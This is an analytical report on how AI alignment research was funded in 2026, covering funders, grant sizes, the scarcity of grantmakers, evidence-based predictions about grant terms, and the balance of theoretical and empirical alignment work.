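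The new Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head and accepts applications all year, and applicants don't need an introduction. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that an open call finds projects no funder would have thought to request, and that a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens. The organisers declined to promise a response time at the launch, and they had not published any grants by 1 November.

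BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, now makes far more small grants. By 1 November it had made 1,181 Rapid Grants worth $3.5 million, an average of about $3,000 each, and applying for one takes about 15 minutes. Its Career Transition Grants, for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time, average about $59,000, and decisions take 12 days. In September, Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. Coefficient had already given BlueDot $25.6 million for its general work, so the two funders are not fully independent.

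At Manifund, applicants post their proposals publicly, and regrantors decide on their own which to support. Donors can also fund projects directly. In the first ten months of 2026, about 167 projects received $7 million through the site, which has about two full-time staff. Public proposals let several funders find the same project, but they may put off researchers who do not want rivals to see their plans.

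### Governments and companies

The UK Alignment Project is the closest of these schemes to a conventional public grant competition. The AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and companies. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Sixty won a share of £27 million, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) announced the awards on 20 February.

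Winners could also receive computing power and regular advice from an AISI researcher. AISI promised a second round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Researchers who had prepared for the summer round will have to look for funding elsewhere or wait for another of AISI's academic programmes.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also backs the project, runs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on mathematical methods for making AI and other critical systems safe. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a cybersecurity call within the programme that accepts proposals at any time, reviews them quarterly and pays each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million.

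In the United States, DARPA and NSF jointly run AI Forge, which funds university-led research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Abstracts for its second cycle were due by 6 November 2026. Academics can also apply to Schmidt Sciences, a private foundation, when it has a call open. For its three AI safety calls in 2026, the foundation named the topics in advance, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It was due to announce results for two of the calls in the summer, but had not named winners for any of the three by 1 November.

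AI companies and their foundations support outside research in several ways:

- OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the UK Alignment Project, whose other backers include Anthropic and Microsoft.
- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes the safety of AI models. By 1 November it had not published the list, and it has no application route for AI safety work.
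- NVIDIA, the chip maker, has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.
- Mercor, a company that sells AI training data, has committed $5 million to a fund that takes applications all year from American and British institutions.
- An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, runs an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million that seems to be winding down. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 awards worth more than $5 million in total, made through calls on named topics such as the evaluation of AI agents.

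Much alignment research involves no grants, because AI companies employ researchers to do it. Google DeepMind has a team for AI safety and alignment, and AISI also employs alignment researchers. No public accounts show how much the companies spend on this work, so its share of the field is unknown, though clearly substantial. Employed researchers do not need an outside panel to renew their funding. Their employer decides what they work on and what they may publish, and changes to grant rules affect them mainly by making it easier or harder to leave. Coefficient hopes that some of them will leave to start their own organisations.

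### Too few grantmakers

By one rough estimate from March 2026, only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Manifund expects the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has no open application, to give away $25 million to $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time staff member.

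Large grants appeal to funders who are short of staff time, as they did to NSF's programme officers. Coefficient's public records for its main AI fund list 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 so far in 2026, averaging $3.2 million. Late entries could change the 2026 average, and the records omit some grants, including the $160 million for Resolution. Coefficient has also encouraged its grantees to grow, so the shortage of staff probably explains only part of the increase in average grant size.

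The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, doubts that grantmakers are so scarce. Replying to Coefficient's recruiting post, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. He asked why, if those evaluators do this well, Coefficient can't do it too.

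The post's author replied that an organisation with room for more money may fall below Coefficient's standard, want other donors, or still be waiting for staff to have time to assess it. New staff would also spend much of their time finding founders, which takes longer than judging applications. This explains why Coefficient wants more staff for its own strategy, but it does not show that money must sit idle in the meantime. Coefficient could pass some of it to evaluators elsewhere, as it already does through BlueDot.

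Others think something else is scarcer. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing head believes the field most needs people who notice important ideas that others have missed, and that more hours of evaluation would help less. The Transformative AI Fund's organisers point to a lack of organisations and founders.

Small projects can also go unfunded for lack of money. In 2026, the new funding database grantmaking.ai ran a $1 million round in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications. Only 33 applications received funding, so at least 58 endorsed projects received none. Lightcone's fund for corrigibility research, which studies AI systems that accept correction, made eight awards from more than 100 applications. Both success rates are below NIH's.

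Much more money may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Mowshowitz points to those who can sell in the initial public offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Coefficient's recruiting post describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years. The Transformative AI Fund's organisers cite Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving for all causes. But share prices may fall, and people often give later than they intend.

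Mowshowitz expects that, by default, much of this money will go to safe and familiar choices, miss small or unusual projects, or stay unspent for years. Even a small part of it would strain the current system. If 5% of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, that would match what the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026. The same 30 to 60 grantmakers would then each have to allocate between $60 million and $120 million a year.

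## What the evidence predicts for alignment research

The research on grants supports six predictions about the effects of the terms that alignment funders offered in late 2026. The ratings below allow for the differences between alignment research and the life sciences, where most of the evidence comes from.

| Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short awards renewed on visible results favour quick empirical work over long theoretical programmes | Moderate | Researchers with five secure years choose long theoretical work no more often than similar researchers on one-year awards |
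| 2. Small, fast grants bring in newcomers and new projects but do not keep people in the field without follow-on money | Moderate | People who narrowly miss their next grant stay in the field as often as those who narrowly win it |
| 3. Funding through contact and search favours people and places the funder already knows | Fairly strong | A search finds as many strangers as an open call that hides applicants' names |
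| 4. Calls with named topics mostly move researchers who are already close to the topic | Moderate | Most winners come from distant fields and stay with the topic after the award ends |
| 5. Letting one evaluator fund a project gives a more varied set of small grants than averaging a panel's scores, with no assurance of higher quality | Strong on variety, moderate on quality | Single evaluators choose what a panel would have chosen, or their choices reliably turn out better |
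| 6. Scarce grantmaker time favours large organisations over individuals | Moderate | Individuals' share of the money stays the same after funders hire many more grantmakers |

### Quick results and long programmes

A researcher who applies for renewal can show only the work she has finished. If her award lasts T months and the next funding decision takes D months, she has T − D months to produce that work. An R01 holder with four years of funding has about three years. A researcher on a one-year award has five months if the next decision takes seven.

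Empirical alignment projects can fit into five months. Projects in Anthropic's research fellowship, for example, are planned for one or two people over four months, according to Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), a study of how people and AI models judge safety proposals. A theorist who expects her first solid result after two years would have to apply for renewal twice with little more than notes to show. Faster decisions would help her somewhat, since a two-month wait would leave ten months of each year's award for research.

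Myers and Tham's survey provides the most direct evidence on whether short grants make researchers hurry. In it, doubling a grant's length cut the share of professors who chose faster work by four percentage points. The Howard Hughes investigators took four or five years to outperform their peers. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH renewed its riskiest grants 4 to 11 percentage points less often than its safest. But risk is different from duration, since a two-week experiment can be risky and a long theoretical programme can progress safely through small proofs. The lower renewal rate therefore supports this prediction only where the theoretical work also looks risky.

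How researchers spend their time would be a better test of the effect than what they write in proposals. Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that scientists may hide their riskiest ideas from a funder they expect to dislike those ideas, and pay for that work from another source.

### Starting and staying

A 15-minute form attracts people who would never spend four weeks on a conventional proposal. Some of them go on to larger grants. Among holders of NSF's small exploratory grants who were known to have applied for ordinary funding later, most went on to larger grants.

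BlueDot's Rapid Grants average about $3,000, which would cover less than three weeks of a $60,000 salary. Such grants can increase the number of people who try alignment research without increasing the number who can make a living from it. Suppose 300 newcomers receive starter grants in a year, and larger funders and employers can support 60 of them. If the number of starter grants doubles but larger funders and employers can still support only 60 people, the share who can stay falls from 20% to 10%. Those who stay may be better, because funders and employers had more people to choose from.

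There is strong evidence from life-science laboratories that people leave when funding stops. Tham and colleagues found that some staff left the country permanently after a funding gap, and that those who left became 90% less likely to publish. It is harder to know how many newcomers a small grant attracts, because funders count recipients but cannot tell which of them would have joined anyway.

### Known people and places

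Someone searching for a founder starts with the names she can think of, then asks people she trusts for more. Grantmakers who read applications use similar information. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists questions about an applicant, including what the references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse the person. A capable newcomer far from London or San Francisco may have no referee the funder recognises.

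Earlier cases suggest the same. A large share of Fast Grants went to scientists at the top twenty institutions, and applicants with personal ties to panel members did better at China's national science foundation. The grantmakers who search for grantees may also come from a narrow group. One reader replied to Coefficient's recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and pointed out that the four recent graduates the post named as successful hires all went to Harvard or Oxford. Those hires were grantmakers rather than grantees, but people usually start a search among their own acquaintances.

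The best evidence against the prediction also comes from the post, whose author writes that much of Coefficient's success in creating new organisations came from founders outside the staff's immediate networks. Coefficient has an interest in believing this, and outsiders could check it only if they knew which founders had earlier ties to its staff or grantees. Even if the prediction is right, knowing applicants may help funders. Li's NIH study found that reviewers close to an applicant's field were biased in its favour but also better at recognising good work.

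### Moving researchers with a named topic

A researcher who changes topic has to learn new methods and give up part of the advantage she has built in her old one. In Myers's study of NIH funding calls, summarised by the American Economic Association, scientists responded much more to how close a call was to their current work than to how much money it offered.

The effort needed to move into alignment depends on a researcher's background. Someone who already trains language models can study deception in those models with much the same tools. A complexity theorist may first have to work out whether any of her methods apply. With equal budgets, a call for evaluations of AI agents will therefore probably draw more good applicants than a call for alignment theory. A funder that wants theory could pay researchers while they learn the field.

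The response to the UK Alignment Project shows that a call with a broad topic can draw wide interest, but not how far applicants would have had to move from their existing research topics. Myers studied scientists with established topics, so the prediction is weaker for students, who have less to give up.

### One supporter or an average

If ten evaluators each fund their favourite project, they may support ten projects that nobody else would have ranked first, whereas a panel that averages scores funds whatever most members like. Wang selected 686 rejected conference papers by average score and 686 by how much reviewers disagreed, and only 67 papers were in both sets. A rule that gives disagreement less weight, like the one Carson and colleagues tested, would change far fewer of the choices made by average score.

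Alignment funders already produce some of this variety. In 2025, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund made grants that only one group of evaluators backed. Such grants tend to be small because an evaluator with $1 million to direct cannot support an organisation that needs $70 million, and because one person's mistake costs less on a small grant.

Variety does not guarantee quality, since choosing papers with one strong supporter did no better than a lottery in Wang's data. The variety will also shrink if the evaluators trained in the same fellowships and read the same forums.

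### Where grantmakers' hours go

Suppose a grantmaker takes 60 hours to investigate a $5 million grant to an organisation and ten hours to investigate a $50,000 grant to an individual. She directs about $83,000 per hour of work on the first grant and $5,000 per hour on the second. The individual's project would have to do about 17 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of her time.

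Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that, with so few grantmakers, much of the field's new money could take years to reach anyone. The growth in Coefficient's average grant and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund fit the prediction, though both also have other explanations.

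Marcus Abramovitch disputed that grantmakers are scarce in a reply to Coefficient's post. He assumed that there are 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that it is better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in the field if someone funded them.

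Coefficient has moved towards searching for founders, even though finding one takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Scarce staff time has therefore not pushed all its money to existing grantees, as a simple version of the prediction would suggest, though founder searches still produce organisations rather than grants to individuals. Funders can also respond to scarce time by spending less of it on each decision. BlueDot does this with its small grants, and Hazell believes that funders across the field now investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year ago.

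### How well the evidence transfers

Predictions 5 and 6 depend mostly on how a rule combines opinions and how many hours a funder has, so they should hold in most fields. Predictions 1, 2 and 4 depend on how researchers respond, and alignment researchers differ from the scientists in the studies.

Many alignment researchers have no permanent post. In Myers and Tham's survey, longer grants increased willingness to take risks more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. A five-year award might therefore do less for independent alignment researchers than the Howard Hughes results suggest, because they must still think about their next job.

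European evidence points the other way. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports that Veugelers and colleagues found early-career winners of European Research Council grants took more risks afterwards than unsuccessful applicants, but found no such effect among advanced researchers. On this evidence, a field of young researchers should respond strongly to secure funding. But part of the gap arose because rejected finalists' work became less novel, so the result may reflect the harm of rejection as much as the benefit of a grant.

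Company jobs change the calculation more. A laboratory head who would lose $1 million with her grant would need a bold project to be worth $95,000 more to her than a safe one. If an alignment researcher can find a well-paid job within weeks, losing her grant might cost her only $20,000. With the same renewal penalty, a bold project would need to be worth only $1,900 more to her, so she has much less reason to avoid risking her grant.

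If an alignment researcher's grant ends and she joins a company, she keeps her income, but her employer may want her to work on something else. Good outside offers therefore give researchers less reason to choose safe projects, but make it easier for a line of research to disappear. They also affect who stays on grants, because people who turn down a much higher salary to work on their own ideas are probably less inclined than most to change those ideas to please a funder.

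These offers are not equally available. An engineer who evaluates language models has skills that companies want, but a philosopher working on the foundations of agency may have no comparable offer. Such a theorist has more to lose from a failed renewal, so prediction 1 may apply most strongly to the people whose work it concerns. However, a biologist's renewal has to support a whole team, while a theorist needs only a salary and perhaps a desk, so $500,000 could pay for one theorist for several years.

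Private alignment funders also know many of their grantees personally. A grantmaker who understands a theoretical programme can recognise progress in unpublished notes and renew the grant before any paper appears, whereas an NIH panel relies heavily on the publication record. Prediction 1 is therefore weaker where a funder's staff can judge theory and have time to read it.

### How far experts agree about safety proposals

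Baig and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether experienced AI safety researchers prefer the same research proposals. They used an AI model to turn 93 human-written proposals into questions that might have prompted them, and added some questions of their own. They kept 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in total. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

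Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Researchers can agree this rarely and still have some ability to pick the better proposal. If each independently identifies it 62% of the time, two researchers will agree only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). But a funder that relied on one such researcher would choose the worse proposal 38% of the time.

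Discussion alone did not help researchers agree with others they had not talked to. Their agreement was 49% afterwards, and separate panels similarly failed to converge in the Wisconsin and Finnish experiments. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs in which the confident researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. They estimate human agreement at 77% on the resulting final test of 92 pairs. Because the test contains only the clearest cases, that figure doesn't measure agreement on the unclear ones a funder faces near its funding line.

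Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers differed:

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know the relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
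| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time would fix the misreadings, but probably not the two largest sources of disagreement, because those reflect different beliefs and values. These two sources also directly support prediction 5, since different evaluators would fund different projects. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal, too little for a considered opinion. But evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round had about nine minutes per application if they kept to their expected hours, so the test may be close to real practice.

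AI models did worse. The best model tested in August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to.

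Some funders plan to use AI to help choose grants. *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure*, a post about the funding database grantmaking.ai, describes how AI could sort incoming applications and collect background on them. *TASTE* gives little support for letting AI do the sorting, but having it collect background might help with the 9% of disagreements that came from not knowing earlier work.

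In the test, ten people from two organisations judged AI-written plans for empirical projects that would take about four months. So it cannot show whether experts agree about long theoretical programmes, which offer fewer early results to argue from.

### When AI agents do the experiments

Prediction 1 assumes that long research programmes will continue to take years. If AI agents can compress a five-year programme into one year, the researcher running it will have results to show at her first review.

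Anthropic has built agents that do part of alignment research. Each agent takes one measurable failure, such as deception, searches the literature, proposes a remedy and trains a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It repeats this many times and keeps what improves the score. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Anthropic chose measurable failures partly because research on them is safer to automate. When only a human can judge the result, an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed.

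Agents may therefore speed up empirical work that has a clear score more than work that lacks one. If they cut a four-month experiment to a week and a five-year conceptual programme to three years, a one-year award would produce dozens of experimental results but still end before the conceptual programme had any. Mathematical theory could gain more, because a computer can check a proof. The prediction would then be weaker for theory that ends in proofs, but would still hold for work on what to prove or measure.

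Agents still have weaknesses in open-ended research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with what researchers in four fields published the following year. The models adopted the fields' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers later used. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, marked the models' proposals down most on their chance of success.

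### If powerful AI is near

The strongest objection to worrying about prediction 1 is that the field may need quick work. Coefficient's recruiting post reports that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, a theory that takes longer than that to develop may come too late to use.

Suppose a researcher can do either five one-year projects in a row or one five-year project, and each year there is a fixed chance that later results will come too late to matter. If each one-year project is worth 1 when it finishes in time, the five-year project must be worth at least the amount in the last column to match their expected total.

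| Yearly chance that time runs out | Expected value of five short projects | Chance the long project finishes in time | Value the long project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 59% | 6.2 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 33% | 8.2 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 17% | 11.5 |

At 30% a year, the long project has to be more than twice as valuable as it would need to be if time were unlimited. A funder that accepts this figure should prefer quick work, even if it gave long awards and renewed them leniently.

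Uncertainty about the date helps the long project, though. If a funder thinks annual rates of 30% and zero are equally likely, the long project needs a value of 5.9, compared with 7.1 at a steady 15%. The long project is useful mainly if there turns out to be plenty of time, and the average rate understates the chance of that. The calculation also treats an unfinished theory as worthless, but one may still help, perhaps by giving AI agents a better problem to work on. It also assumes that short projects keep their value, but a quick study of today's models may reveal little about their successors.

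Experts also rate some near-term work highly on its merits. *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. Early warning, monitoring, capability evaluations and oversight of agents were among the areas they rated most promising. Tractability ratings favour work with a clear next step, but the specialists also rated importance.

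Researchers and funders who expect powerful AI soon would choose much the same projects under any grant rules, so a field full of quick empirical projects would not prove that short awards had caused it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing researchers who expect powerful AI equally soon but differ in job security. Company researchers do not face grant renewals, but their employers may also want quick results, so tenured academics are a better comparison. If tenured academics who expect powerful AI within a few years do as much quick empirical work as independent researchers on one-year grants, the length of the awards probably matters little.

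## What alignment researchers work on, compared with the predictions

The most detailed recent count of alignment research is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which Coefficient Giving paid for. The team searched papers, forum posts and Twitter for work published between November 2024 and November 2025. They kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links and sorted them into research agendas, spending about two hours on each agenda. Adding up the works listed under each agenda gives this mix:

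| Area | Works listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring models without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluation | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of several AIs, and whose values AI should follow | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by design | 13 | 2% |

The total of 772 counts some works more than once, because a paper can belong to several agendas. A reader who commented on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also found that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of three works under one agenda. These errors are probably too small to change the overall picture. The bigger limitation, which Arb Research acknowledges, is that the review mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. An engineer who publishes four short papers a year also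 adds much more to the count than a theorist who publishes one long paper every two years.

Theory is also far behind by headcount. Arb Research's estimates for eight of the nine theory agendas add up to between 14 and 73 full-time researchers. It estimates that more than 500 people, most of them in company teams, work on a single agenda, which is repeatedly adjusting models towards the behaviour developers want. By another rough count, about 12 of the 620 people at technical AI safety organisations in 2025 were at organisations devoted to theory, compared with 122 at interpretability organisations and 100 at evaluation organisations. That count put each organisation in only one category, so it missed theorists at places like Google DeepMind.

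Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind, one new organisation and some scattered individuals. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if incremental work on present models is included, and that dismissing that work would be a mistake. The two sides disagree mainly about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Both accept that few people work on methods meant to hold at any level of capability.

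### How the mix changed

*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) compiles 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Foundational work may not have shrunk at all, because its share would have fallen anyway as everything else grew. The first period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. In the last period, which covers two and a half years, 6% of the 82 events other than grants would be about five. The search was also more thorough for recent years.

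The same author found 351 AI safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Interpretability papers rose from 69 to 657, so interpretability grew about as fast as the whole field.

Figures for funding by area are much less reliable. *A genealogy of AI safety* itemises $764 million in grants, including $326 million for building the field, $97 million for evaluation and only $1 million for interpretability. The interpretability figure is almost certainly far too low. The dataset itemises only $177 million from Coefficient across all years, while Manifund reports that Coefficient's public records list $324 million for its main AI fund in 2025 alone. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publish recipients and amounts but not totals for areas such as theory and interpretability, so somebody would have to classify the grants one by one.

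### Groups and people who stayed or left

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known example of a group moving away from theory. It turned to the mathematics of idealised agents in 2013, then moved from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. A comment on *PSA* quotes MIRI's Rob Bensinger as saying it still has a very small alignment team but mainly tries to increase the chance that there is enough time to solve the problem. This suggests that MIRI moved because it changed its mind about what was useful, not because a funder refused to renew its theoretical work. SFF recommended MIRI for funding in 2025, after the change, so the recommendation isn't evidence that SFF's evaluators would have funded the mathematics.

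A smaller group, Vanessa Kosoy and her colleagues, is still building a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. Arb Research estimates that about three people work on it and lists four funders: SFF, Coefficient, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Having four funders protects the group if one drops out, but three people may have to satisfy several sets of rules.

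Small agendas are also vulnerable to events that have nothing to do with research, because one lost grant can be a large part of their total funding. John Wentworth studies how different minds come to share the same concepts. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on this topic. In 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation to fund him because of public statements, although it had already paid an advance grant.

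In 2026, Florian Dietz, an independent researcher, won $20,000 from the Corrigibility Research Fund to study models with a separate channel for reporting their own misbehaviour. That would cover four months of a $60,000 annual salary. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, praises Dietz's record, notes that he depends on grants like this one, and hopes that a big funder will give him more substantial support.

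Other recipients of small grants have founded organisations. The ARM Fund, a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund, lists Marius Hobbhahn among the older fund's past grantees. He later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and had about 19 staff in 2025.

The MATS training programme began as a side project of students linked to Stanford. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says that Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and that its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, admits 4–7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger chose MATS as an example of a small grant that succeeded, so it cannot show how often small grants succeed. The 80% figure is also weak evidence of MATS's effect, because people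 who can get into such a selective programme might have found jobs in the field anyway.

Many of those alumni work for AI companies. *Survey of AI safety* includes the view that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for these companies. If so, some philanthropic training money is spent preparing staff for company teams, which choose their own research topics. A list of alumni by employer and research area would show how much of the money is spent this way.

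### Funds for neglected theory

Some funders have tried to correct the mix of research. The website of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values but only six that address the difficulty of building AI that accepts correction. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages alone, was set up to fund work on the second problem. According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, he expected typical grants to be $5,000 to $35,000 for work that would begin in 2026, though results could come in 2027.

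Applicants in the first round of corrigibility grants asked for about $2.5 million in total, and Harms awarded $132,000 to eight projects. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, Harms (2026) names three promising kinds of work that almost nobody proposed: philosophy, formal mathematics, and research on how corrigibility relates to the welfare of AI systems. Many applicants instead proposed testing whether current models resist correction, which he considered easy and not very interesting.

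Only two of the eight awards, totaling $40,000, went mainly to theory. One pays an economist and a philosophy graduate to spend eight weeks trying to define corrigibility mathematically. The other supports a new group that studies how to give AI agents goals that leave them open to correction. The remaining $92,000 pays for experiments on current models or tools for studying them. One of those grants went to Ben Saudek, an undergraduate who had spent the summer on the theory of corrigibility and then applied for money to train a model. Harms gave him $3,000 and wrote that he hoped the project would not distract Saudek from theory.

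By November, the fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Prizes suit theorists because theorists don't have to promise results by a date, but someone else has to fund the work first. The first grants are too recent to have produced much, and the fund had not announced the results of its second round by 1 November.

ILIAD, a group that supports foundational alignment research, takes proposals at any time, including from people outside universities. It previously called for theory-driven research on a common type of neural network, but no longer posts that call. It does not publish grant sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much theory its calls have produced.

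ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds mathematical methods, is much larger. Arb Research lists only five works from 2025 under the agenda closest to the programme's, which covers AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. This is not yet a sign of failure, because some of the programme's output may belong to other fields and large mathematical projects take time.

### How the predictions fare

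Most of these data predate the changes funders made in 2026, so they can be used to test the effects of grant terms that alignment funders had used for years, but not the effects of Lightcone Commons or Project Tailwind.

| Prediction | Verdict | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Short awards favour quick empirical work | The mix fits, but the cause is untestable | Length of each award, and what similar researchers did on short and long ones |
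| 2. Small grants bring people in but do not keep them | First half supported, second half untestable | Where all applicants, funded or not, worked two and five years later |
| 3. Contact and search favour known people | Supported in one small fund, untestable for the largest funders | How each grantee and rejected candidate first met the funder |
| 4. Named topics attract researchers who are already close | Untestable | Applicants' work before the call and after the award |
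| 5. Single evaluators give variety without assured quality | Variety weakly supported, quality untestable | Each evaluator's choices, and results for funded and unfunded projects |
| 6. Scarce staff time favours large organisations | Supported by shares of money, but not by numbers of grants | Money by type of recipient, with staff hours per grant |

### Why theory is scarce

Short awards cannot easily explain why theory's share of the work fell, because small grants are not new. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report describes ten grants worth up to $505,000 in total. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) describes 18 more from a later round, worth $982,469. Both rounds averaged $50,000 to $55,000 a grant, somewhat more than the fund's lifetime average. If grant terms were similar before and after theory's share fell, something else probably started the fall,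 though short awards could still make it harder to reverse.

Company hiring is probably the largest other influence. Safety teams are less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies that Arb Research compares, but a small share of a large company can outnumber all the theorists. Investors have also funded interpretability, including $50 million in venture capital that *A genealogy of AI safety* records for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Governments paid for much of the growth in evaluation by setting up institutes to test AI models.

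Views of what is useful also changed. One commenter on *PSA* argues that theory is in a slump because researchers struggle to connect it to large language models, which companies built largely by trial and error. Christiano thinks ARC's theory does connect to them. He adds that incremental work naturally looks more attractive as AI improves, because current problems become more like the long-term ones researchers worry about.

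Access to models is a weaker explanation. Outsiders often cannot train or inspect the best models, which should push them towards theory, which requires no access. But many can still experiment on models with published weights, so limited access may affect which experiments they run more than whether they run any.

The Corrigibility Research Fund provides the most useful evidence on funders' priorities. Harms wanted theory but received few proposals for it, so the shortage began before he chose anyone, which counts against the idea that funders simply reject good theory. But his grants fund only a few weeks or months of work, and a theorist with a five-year plan may have seen no point in applying. A funder could test whether grant length explains the shortage by issuing the same call twice, once with short awards and once with five-year awards.

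### Whether newcomers stay

Small grants reach many people. BlueDot reported 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, all but 27 of them made that year. Most of the winners in Harms's first round were new to the field or not yet established in it. Some of these people would have started without a grant, but a physician who asks for $1,500 to run a pilot study probably had few other funders to ask.

Two past funding shocks could show whether people stay in the field without follow-on money. The FTX Future Fund had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. New money stopped at once, and some recipients had to return what they had received. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report announced that the fund was putting on hold about 40% of the grants it considered good enough to make. A researcher with the fund's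 records could compare applicants just above and below that cutoff.

Such a study would have to distinguish researchers who leave grant funding from those who leave the field. Harms worries that his most promising grantees will join Anthropic, where they might still work on safety.

### Known people and nearby topics

Harms writes that he often learns more from who an applicant is than from the application. He admits that this gives known people more than their ideal share and makes the field insular. Several winners also had early contact with him. Two had written to him after hearing him on a podcast in the spring, before the deadline, and others improved weak first proposals after he commented on them.

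AI-written applications make it harder for applicants the funder doesn't know to compete. Harms counts obvious AI prose against applicants, and he regrets that this hurts brilliant outsiders who lack the background to write a convincing proposal. He still funded a robotics entrepreneur, a palliative-care physician and an engineer in Tokyo. His stated wish to bring in outsiders apparently offset some of the advantage of being known. That advantage may also be partly deserved if a record of interest in alignment predicts good work.

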